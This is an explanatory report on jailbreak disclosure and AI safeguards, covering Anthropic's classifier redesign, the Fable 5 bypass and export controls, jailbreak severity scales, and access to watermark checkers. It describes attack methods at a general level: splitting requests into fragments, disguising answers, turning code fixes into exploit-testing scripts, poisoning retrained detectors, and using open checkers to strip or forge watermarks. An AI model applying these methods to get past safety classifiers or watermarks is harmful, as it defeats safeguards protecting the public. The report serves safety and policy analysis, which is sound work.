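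Fixed tests are still cheap and repeatable. A company can run one after every change to check whether an old vulnerability has returned, a task that would waste human testers' time. But it can't use the score to predict how often attackers will succeed. Adding the jailbreaks that won the February demo to the test set doesn't change this, because the next attacker will start from whatever still works.

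## Whether defenders repair faster than attackers reuse

A jailbreak found in a trial strengthens the defence only if the company that owns the detector hears about it and repairs the detector before attackers use it. The finder has to report the jailbreak, and the company has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, and then change the detector without blocking too many honest users. In the meantime, the finder may tell friends, or somebody else may find the same jailbreak independently.

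### How long a repair takes

Repair times depend mostly on the kind of fault, as three cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest.

| Fault | Repair | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two software flaws in ChatGPT agent, reported by American government testers | OpenAI corrected the software | One business day |
| A way to make Claude Fable 5 look for software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards | Anthropic trained a new classifier | Less than three weeks |
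| Separate checks on prompts and answers in Anthropic's early classifiers | Anthropic redesigned the system | Up to 11 months after the public demo |

Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around a classifier can also act as jailbreaks, so they recommend testing the whole system. Engineers can fix such a bug completely, but a classifier that blocks one jailbreak may still miss similar wordings.

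Google gives this difficulty as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. They disagree, because some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can corrupt a detector retrained this way by planting examples among the submissions it learns from.

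### When the same jailbreak works elsewhere

A repair at one company does not protect the others. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on chatbots from four companies and publishes it after 30 days. Each company needs 14 days to repair its detector. If she tells all four at the start, they all finish before she publishes. If she can tell only one, the other three learn of the jailbreak on the same day as attackers and stay exposed for 14 days.

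Telling all four is often impossible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons-related bug bounties don't make clear whether testers may warn another company. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

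How much this matters depends on how well jailbreaks transfer. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the same attacks, tested on four leading models, produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest. But in Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, attacks that had beaten one of the strongest models often worked on the others too. The two tests used different kinds of attack, but their results are consistent if a method that beats a strong defence usually beats weaker ones and the reverse is rare.

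If that is right, a demo of a well-guarded chatbot may produce jailbreaks that most endanger the owner's competitors. Even after the owner repairs its own detector, attackers can still use those jailbreaks on other models. An attacker who can make do with any capable model will start with the worst-guarded one anyway.

### Why Anthropic redesigned its classifiers

The system that the public attacked in February 2025 had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic's later testing found two general ways around them. Some attacks split the request into harmless-looking fragments, which the model put back together. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without the prompt.

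More training examples wouldn't have solved the problem of disguised answers, because the answer classifier never received the prompt. The exchange classifier receives both the prompt and the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also expected it to catch more of the fragmented requests, because the model often reassembles the pieces in ways that resemble the ciphers the classifier has learned to block.

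Both kinds of attack make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. Someone who reuses a jailbreak may therefore get poor answers, although the researchers expect attackers to develop versions that do less damage.

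The exchange classifier cost more to run, so Anthropic then put much of its effort into reducing that cost. The table sets the oldest system's cost at 100.

| System | Computing cost of the detector | Queries refused in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a linear probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

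Some of the saving came from newer models and better engineering rather than the two-stage design. The updated second-stage classifier alone needed a third as much computing as its predecessor. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% in its early 2025 system to 0.05%. A later implementation of the same two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of harmless queries, so most of the improvement came before the redesign. The final system refuses slightly more of them than the exchange classifier did, though Anthropic measured the two systems on different models and at different times.

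The demo probably contributed little to the redesign. It proved that a universal jailbreak existed, which may have persuaded Anthropic to keep looking. But Cunningham and colleagues attribute the discovery of the two weaknesses to additional testing, and they thank HackerOne, FAR.AI, the British and American government institutes and their own paid testers, who found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old design. A common cause is easier to recognise in 13 examples than in the one or two universal jailbreaks from the demo, which a company might have blocked individually.

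Anthropic published simplified examples of both kinds of attack in January 2026, when it had a replacement ready. Another company that still judged prompts and answers separately would have learned of the weakness at the same time as attackers, unless someone had warned it privately.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to a small number of partners who use it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the White House that the safeguards could fail, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

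Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, in which the company said that the order arrived at 5:21 pm without specific details of the threat. A script Willison was running recorded that he lost access at 9:59 pm.

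On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

#### What Amazon had found

Katie Moussouris gives the most detailed account of the method in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to look for security problems in open-source code with known vulnerabilities and in new code where they had planted some. When Fable 5 refused, they asked it to fix the code and then, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

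Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, considers this ordinary defensive work. Anthropic largely agrees, but adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Both may be describing the same output, because testing a security patch often means attempting the attack it should stop.

Her account isn't fully independent, because Anthropic chose her to read the paper. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Dozens of security experts, including her, signed an open letter against the controls, but she says the others had not read Amazon's paper.

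According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of having already reused the method. The report didn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed the suggestion and said the White House had never raised it with the company.

| Claim | Who makes it | Support |
|---|---|---|
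| The test used known or planted vulnerabilities | Moussouris | She read the paper, which Anthropic had given her |
| Weaker models can find the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic and the open letter | Anthropic's own tests |
| A group linked to China may have used the method | US officials, according to Semafor | Unclear, and Anthropic disputes it |
| Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the models | Anthropic | A White House official says that hours of requests came first |
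| The new classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Anthropic's own tests |
| The safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" | CAISI, according to Anthropic | CAISI tested the old and new versions |

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models matters most to the dispute. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find every vulnerability in Amazon's report, and that even its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit. If so, attackers gained nothing from the results Amazon demonstrated.

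But the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities Amazon tried. The same request might also have made Fable 5 find flaws that no other model could, which is the ability its safeguards exist to control. Anthropic says the method exposed no such ability, and no public evidence contradicts this. An official with a day to decide would have had trouble ruling out that possibility, though the government could have asked for a test for it before cutting off every customer.

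#### What the new classifier repaired

The 99% figure applies to the specific method in Amazon's report. It doesn't measure how often the classifier stops someone who rewrites the request after being blocked. Anthropic says the few answers that still get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities, so the repair probably did little to stop anyone from finding them. The repair is useful because it stops people from using the same wording to get at any abilities Fable 5 has that Opus 4.8 lacks.

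Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the method, but it doesn't say how many more false positives this caused. After the relaunch, Moussouris argued that bugs stay in software when a guardrail makes them harder for defenders to find.

### What the safety margin protects

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. It wants to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both criminals and security staff do, such as breaking into a network to test it. It wants to allow benign work, such as debugging. Low-risk work that usually helps defenders falls in between, including searching for vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The safety margin covers much of the low-risk work and some of the benign work.

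Suppose that a classifier gives every harmful request a score of at least 0.7. With a threshold of 0.7, a rewording that lowers the score by only 0.01 could let a harmful request through. If the company sets the threshold at 0.4 instead, it has a margin of 0.3, and the rewording has to lower the score by more than that. A trick that lowers scores by 0.2 would get a low-risk request past the classifier, say from 0.55 to 0.35, but a harmful request that started at 0.75 would still score 0.55 and be blocked. However, the lower threshold also blocks honest people's requests that score between 0.4 and 0.7.

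The margin also gives the company time to study and block a trick that works only on low-risk requests before anyone extends it to harmful ones. But the margin doesn't help against a jailbreak that lowers the score of almost any request to nearly zero. It helps less when a harmless request is only one step away from a harmful one, as finding a vulnerability sometimes is from writing an exploit for it.

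A wide margin can also make a detector look weaker than it is. Visitors to a demo will find many ways to get answers that the detector first blocked, and most of those answers will be harmless, but outsiders will see only that a blocked answer was later given. Anthropic says Amazon's finding was of this kind. An owner who invites the public to attack a detector with a wide margin should announce beforehand which answers would count as harmful, because an explanation given afterwards will sound like an excuse.

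### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

The White House reasoned that if American researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signatories of the open letter replied that easy access to an ability matters little if the ability isn't special, and pointed out that the controls did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which has similar abilities. Techzine also judged the bypass minor in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but conceded that it knew few of the details.

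A common scale could at least have made it obvious that the two sides were measuring different things. In July, Anthropic published a draft with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. The Frontier Model Forum later released a similar draft for comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Anthropic is a founding member of the forum, which advises against relying on its scale yet. Both drafts cover only cyberattacks.

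| Question | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's draft |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | If no further, the whole finding rates CJS-0 | Top score if the model performs much as it would without safeguards |
| For how many tasks does it work? | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability | Top score for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
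| How much skill and effort does it take to use? | Higher scores when the model does more of the work | Top score if a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | Zero if finding it takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure |

Anthropic's draft adds up the four scores to get a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it when the company has no quick repair, or when a narrow jailbreak produces one extremely dangerous result.

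The scale's most important feature is its moving baseline. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. On Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0, three weeks after the government had treated it as a national security matter. Anthropic clearly has an interest in a scale that gives this result, though that doesn't make the principle wrong.

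The principle has an awkward consequence when two companies' models have the same dangerous ability and someone finds a jailbreak for each. Each jailbreak adds nothing beyond what the other model already offers, so both could rate zero even though attackers can get the ability from either model. To avoid this, the scale's baseline would have to exclude any ability that attackers can reach only through another jailbreak. Severity would also depend on the least guarded capable model on the market, which a company with good safeguards doesn't control.

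### Whether to invite, report or publish

Anthropic's experience gives other companies a reason to worry about what outside testers might find. Techzine suggests that experience frightened OpenAI into releasing GPT-5.6 in stages. Legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned in 2024 that companies may avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could help someone sue them for negligence.

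Refusing to hold public demos wouldn't have spared Anthropic. Amazon's researchers didn't need a demo, and their report reached the White House without being published. A company could discourage its business partners from testing, but it would then know less about its weaknesses. Anthropic instead promised to tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and to let officials test models and safeguards before release. This makes surprises less likely but doesn't stop officials from overreacting, which is why Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called for clear rules and consistent standards for such decisions.

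Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise its terms, which let anyone submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The company's programme for chemical and biological weapons is closed, and they attribute the difference to the political pressure after June rather than to the relative danger. Pressure probably played a part, but safety is also a reason for the difference, because a successful weapons jailbreak can itself produce dangerous instructions.

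The new programme pays nothing. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a finder may sell it to criminals instead. It has promised to monitor its reporting channels around the clock and to start work on the most severe findings as soon as it confirms them, but it hasn't set a deadline for finishing repairs.

Some finders skip these channels and post on social media. Soon after the June launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards and published examples. Anthropic replied that the examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core protections, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. After the suspension, such a post could lead to every customer losing access to a model, which gives responsible finders more reason to keep quiet and attention-seekers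 more reason to exaggerate.

If someone announces a jailbreak but withholds the method, attackers have little to copy, but nobody else can check the claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would test such claims privately, grade them, warn every affected company at once and let the finder publish after a limited period. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988, receiving reports of flaws and coordinating repairs among companies. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre. Companies don't have to respond to those reports. The proposed clearinghouse would also publish how long each company takes to repair its models, so outsiders could compare those times with how quickly attackers reuse what they find.

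## Detectors that are useless unless people can query them

A detector of AI-made content helps only the people who can get results from it, whereas the public loses little when outsiders can't query a chatbot's safety classifier. Even an accurate detector is useless to a newspaper editor with a suspicious photograph if she isn't allowed to use it. A social network could run the detector for its users, but its labels would bring back the detection dilemma by showing forgers which copies had passed.

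Keeping everyone out would make these detectors useless, so their owners have to decide who gets access and how much to tell them. The risk depends heavily on the kind of mark the detector looks for.

### How a text watermark is checked

A text watermark is a slight bias in the choice of words. In one common design, the AI model uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, called green and red, and then favours green words. The division changes after every word, so readers don't notice anything. Someone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green words. If a passage of *n* words has *g* green ones, the checker calculates

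*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2).

This is how many standard deviations the count is above the half expected by chance. For 130 green words out of 200, *z* is about 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score as high. Short texts are hard to check because the same proportion of green words is weaker evidence in a smaller sample. For 13 out of 20, *z* is only 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked passages would score as high.

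Rewriting a marked passage brings the number of green words back towards half. Suppose the checker flags any 200-word passage with at least 129 green words, and a student's passage has 140. If he can use the checker, he can stop rewriting as soon as the flag disappears instead of guessing how much to change. On average, that would take random changes to about a sixth of the words.

A forger instead wants to put the mark on something genuine so that people dismiss it as AI-made. He can't count green words without the key, but he could use an open checker to find out when an imitation passes. Entrants in the SDMI and BOWS contests got the same kind of feedback from online checkers.

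A watermark's key is much closer to Kerckhoffs's key than a safety classifier's weights are. Google says in *SynthID Detector* that it has open-sourced its text watermarking method, so other developers can use it in their own models. Knowing the method doesn't reveal a developer's key. But keeping the key secret gives less protection once strangers can send thousands of texts to a checker that uses it.

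Some attackers don't need a checker. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can make the company's text watermark undetectable. Some older Claude models may not mark their text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. An attacker who doesn't care about the exact wording can have another model paraphrase the text, so a checker is more useful to someone who wants to change as little as possible.

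Claude can leave its mark on text that it has only proofread or translated, so a forger could more easily discredit a genuine statement by having Claude rework it and circulating the result. Anthropic warns that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text, not who wrote it.

### Why a signed label can stay open

When Claude makes an image in a supported format, it attaches a signed note to the file's metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* offers anyone a checker that reads the note in the visitor's browser, without uploading the file.

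Digital signatures use two keys. The company signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key, which doesn't help them sign anything. A forger gets no closer to a valid signature however many altered files he submits. He could run the same test on his own computer, because any C2PA-aware program can read the note.

| | Signed label in a file | Statistical watermark in text |
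|---|---|---|
| What the checker uses | A public key | Usually a secret key |
| What an open checker tells a forger | Nothing useful | Whether an imitation has passed |
| What an open checker tells a remover | Almost nothing, since removal is already easy | When to stop editing |
| What removes the mark | A screenshot, or saving the file in another format | Heavy rewriting |

Signed labels can be open for anyone to check partly because they are so easy to remove. A valid Claude label is good evidence that Claude processed the file, but a missing label is very weak evidence that it didn't. Watermarks are meant to identify files that have no label, so a company can't avoid the access problem by using labels alone.

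### Who can use the checkers now

Anthropic's text-watermark detector is in private preview. The company gives access to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Others can register their interest, and Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

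Google is much more open with images and audio. It had put its SynthID watermark on more than 20 billion pieces of content by the time it published *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Anyone can upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. Google later added video, up to 100 MB and 90 seconds, in every country and language the app supports. InfoQ (2026) reports that the app also checks audio, and that Google plans to bring verification to its search engine and Chrome.

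Google also has a more detailed portal for professionals. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* limits it to active journalists and people who verify content for a living. Applicants need a work email address linked to a Google account, which Google says is for SynthID's security. Google may be unable to support institutions in some countries for legal reasons, and it directs people who don't qualify to the Gemini app. Companies that want to check content automatically can register for early access to an API.

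A forger who wants to know whether an altered picture still carries SynthID can therefore ask Gemini. Closing the portal withholds only the extra detail it offers, and the Gemini app already gives some detail. In Google's example, Gemini reports finding the watermark between the 10th and 20th seconds of a soundtrack. This would help an editor find a fake voice in a genuine recording, but it would also show someone trying to remove the watermark which ten seconds to alter.

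When Google launched the portal in 2025, Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025) pointed out in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* that it worked mainly on content from Google's own services. That is changing, because OpenAI has agreed to adopt SynthID alongside C2PA labels, and Nvidia is using it in its Cosmos models. Editors may need fewer separate checkers, but a method for removing the watermark from one company's images might also work on another's, unless the companies' versions differ enough.

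### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated content detectable. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how they can do so. Independent experts wrote the code, which is voluntary and which Anthropic has signed. The Act's requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before then have until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission.

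If the public may see a system's output, signatories must give the public a free way to check it. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its checker is expensive to run, but the fee must be proportionate to the cost. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that this exception first appeared in the final version. No signatory may charge authorities, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions or civil society organisations, or limit the number of requests they make.

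Companies may restrict watermark checks on plain text to verified experts from these groups until more reliable methods become standard. They may do the same for forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI generation when there is no watermark. The code's reason for both restrictions is the risk of wrong or confusing results, not the risk of attack. For example, a teacher who doesn't know that proofreading can leave a watermark might accuse a student who used Claude only to correct her spelling. Anthropic's private preview fits this exception.

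Companies must protect their checkers with good cybersecurity practice where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks. The code encourages rate limits but doesn't require them, and it bars companies from limiting how many requests the protected groups make. An attacker who passed as a researcher could make unlimited queries, so security depends mostly on verifying that users belong to those groups. However, fraudsters have already used research programmes to get access to Claude.

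The code's privacy rules make attacks harder to notice. Companies must delete submitted content immediately after checking it, although they can keep minimal records, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. A company can therefore see that one account has made 10,000 checks, but without the files it can't tell whether these were 10,000 versions of one photograph. It might be able to keep a short digital fingerprint of each file, which would be similar for similar pictures, if regulators accepted this as minimal data.

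Changing the watermark is also a slower remedy than updating a safety classifier. A company can mark new content with a new key, but any replacement checker must still recognise content marked with the old one. An attacker can therefore still use what she has learned about the old watermark against any content that carries it. She might also be able to forge the old watermark on new content, unless the checker tests when the content was made.

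Fact-checkers currently have to upload an image by hand to each company's checker, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark checkers work together. They could route queries to the right checker automatically, put a public signpost in the content that identifies the checker to use, run a shared service, or use another method that works equally well. Any of these options must include safeguards against misuse, because a single point of access would also save attackers time.

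### California's free checking tool

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Lawmakers later moved the date to 2 August, partly to match the EU, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). From that date, companies whose AI systems had more than a million monthly users had to offer a free "AI detection tool". Neither Meta nor Google answered the outlet's questions about whether they were complying.

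The rules changed again within two months. SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, replaced the detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool", according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The law also removed the million-user threshold, so small companies now have the same duty, though they can direct users to a suitable third-party tool.

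| | European code | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, as a way of meeting a legal duty | Compulsory |
| Content to check | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Price | Free, except for heavy use of some small companies' checkers | Free |
| Permitted limits on access | Experts only for plain-text watermarks and forensic detectors; general security measures | "Reasonable limitations" to prevent malicious misuse |
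| Personal data | Companies delete submissions after the check | Companies may ask only for what compliance strictly requires |

California leaves out text, which has the watermarks that are hardest to check reliably, but it still has to deal with attacks on other kinds of watermark. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, acknowledged in a statement to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) that some ways of marking content can't yet withstand spoofing, file compression or added noise.

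The exception for malicious misuse leaves room for judgement. A cap on repeated checks of slightly altered copies would probably count as reasonable. Reserving the tool for journalists probably wouldn't, since National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) describes the required tool as "publicly accessible".

Companies also can't demand more personal information from the tool's users than the law strictly requires. This protects a whistleblower who wants to check a video anonymously, but it may prevent a company from asking every visitor for identification. Limiting queries per internet address is a weaker substitute because attackers can use proxies.

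### Who loses when a detector is closed

Access rules that seem reasonable in Berlin or San Francisco may exclude people elsewhere who need these tools more. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, has worked on this problem since 2018. *TRIED*, by WITNESS staff members anlen and Wojciak, describes a "detection equity gap" between what detectors can do technically and how useful they are in the places that most need them. Its main concern is for journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups in the Global Majority, the countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere that are home to most of the world's people.

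Their evidence comes from interviews and from cases between March 2023 and April 2025 in which WITNESS put local fact-checkers in touch with forensic experts. One video, which supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine, was too blurry for detection tools to analyse. A walkie-talkie recording from the war in Sudan had different sound frequencies from the detectors' training data. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake. The experts concluded that it was authentic but found this hard to demonstrate.

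These cases show how detectors fail in practice, but not how often. In most of them, the experts had detectors but still struggled to get accurate results, so giving everyone the same tools wouldn't solve problems such as blurry video. Watermark checkers avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the speaker's language or accent, but they can't identify a fake made by a program that adds no watermark.

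Access still matters because people need to try a detector to find out where it fails. A fact-checker in Accra who could test one on local voices would learn before an election whether to trust it. She could also tell the developer which recordings to add to the training data.

The usual reply is that a forger can use an open detector too, and may have more time to practise than a small newsroom does. Journalists could then be relying on a tool that the most dangerous fakes already evade. anlen and Wojciak themselves recognise this danger, and ask how developers should balance transparency against the risk of reverse-engineering.

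Fact-checkers often have trouble interpreting a confidence score, so anlen and Wojciak want detectors to identify the moments or regions where manipulation occurred. Such explanations make that balance harder to strike, because they are more useful than a yes or no to someone trying to evade the detector.

One compromise is to give people answers without giving them the detector. WITNESS's own scheme, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, has experts examine suspicious material for fact-checkers. A forger can't easily send the experts a thousand versions of the same video. But the experts can handle only so many cases, and some are urgent. The California committee cites a fake recording of a Slovak candidate that spread only days before the 2023 election.

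Vetted access is faster, but the current conditions favour established organisations in rich countries. Freelancers can identify themselves as such on Google's form, but they still need a corporate email address. Anthropic watermarks text from supported models worldwide, but the only civil society groups on its access list are those in the EU. The European code's list of protected groups has no such restriction, though the code covers checkers made available in the EU. A human rights group in Nairobi could receive text with Claude's watermark and have no clear right to check it, unless Anthropic accepted the group as a fact-checker or researcher.

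Admitting that group would add little risk if Anthropic could verify it as reliably as it could verify a group in Berlin. Verification may be harder where the company has no staff or local contacts, but regional press associations or organisations such as WITNESS could vouch for applicants. Anthropic could then give those applicants detailed results that would be risky to show everyone, such as which passages carry the mark.
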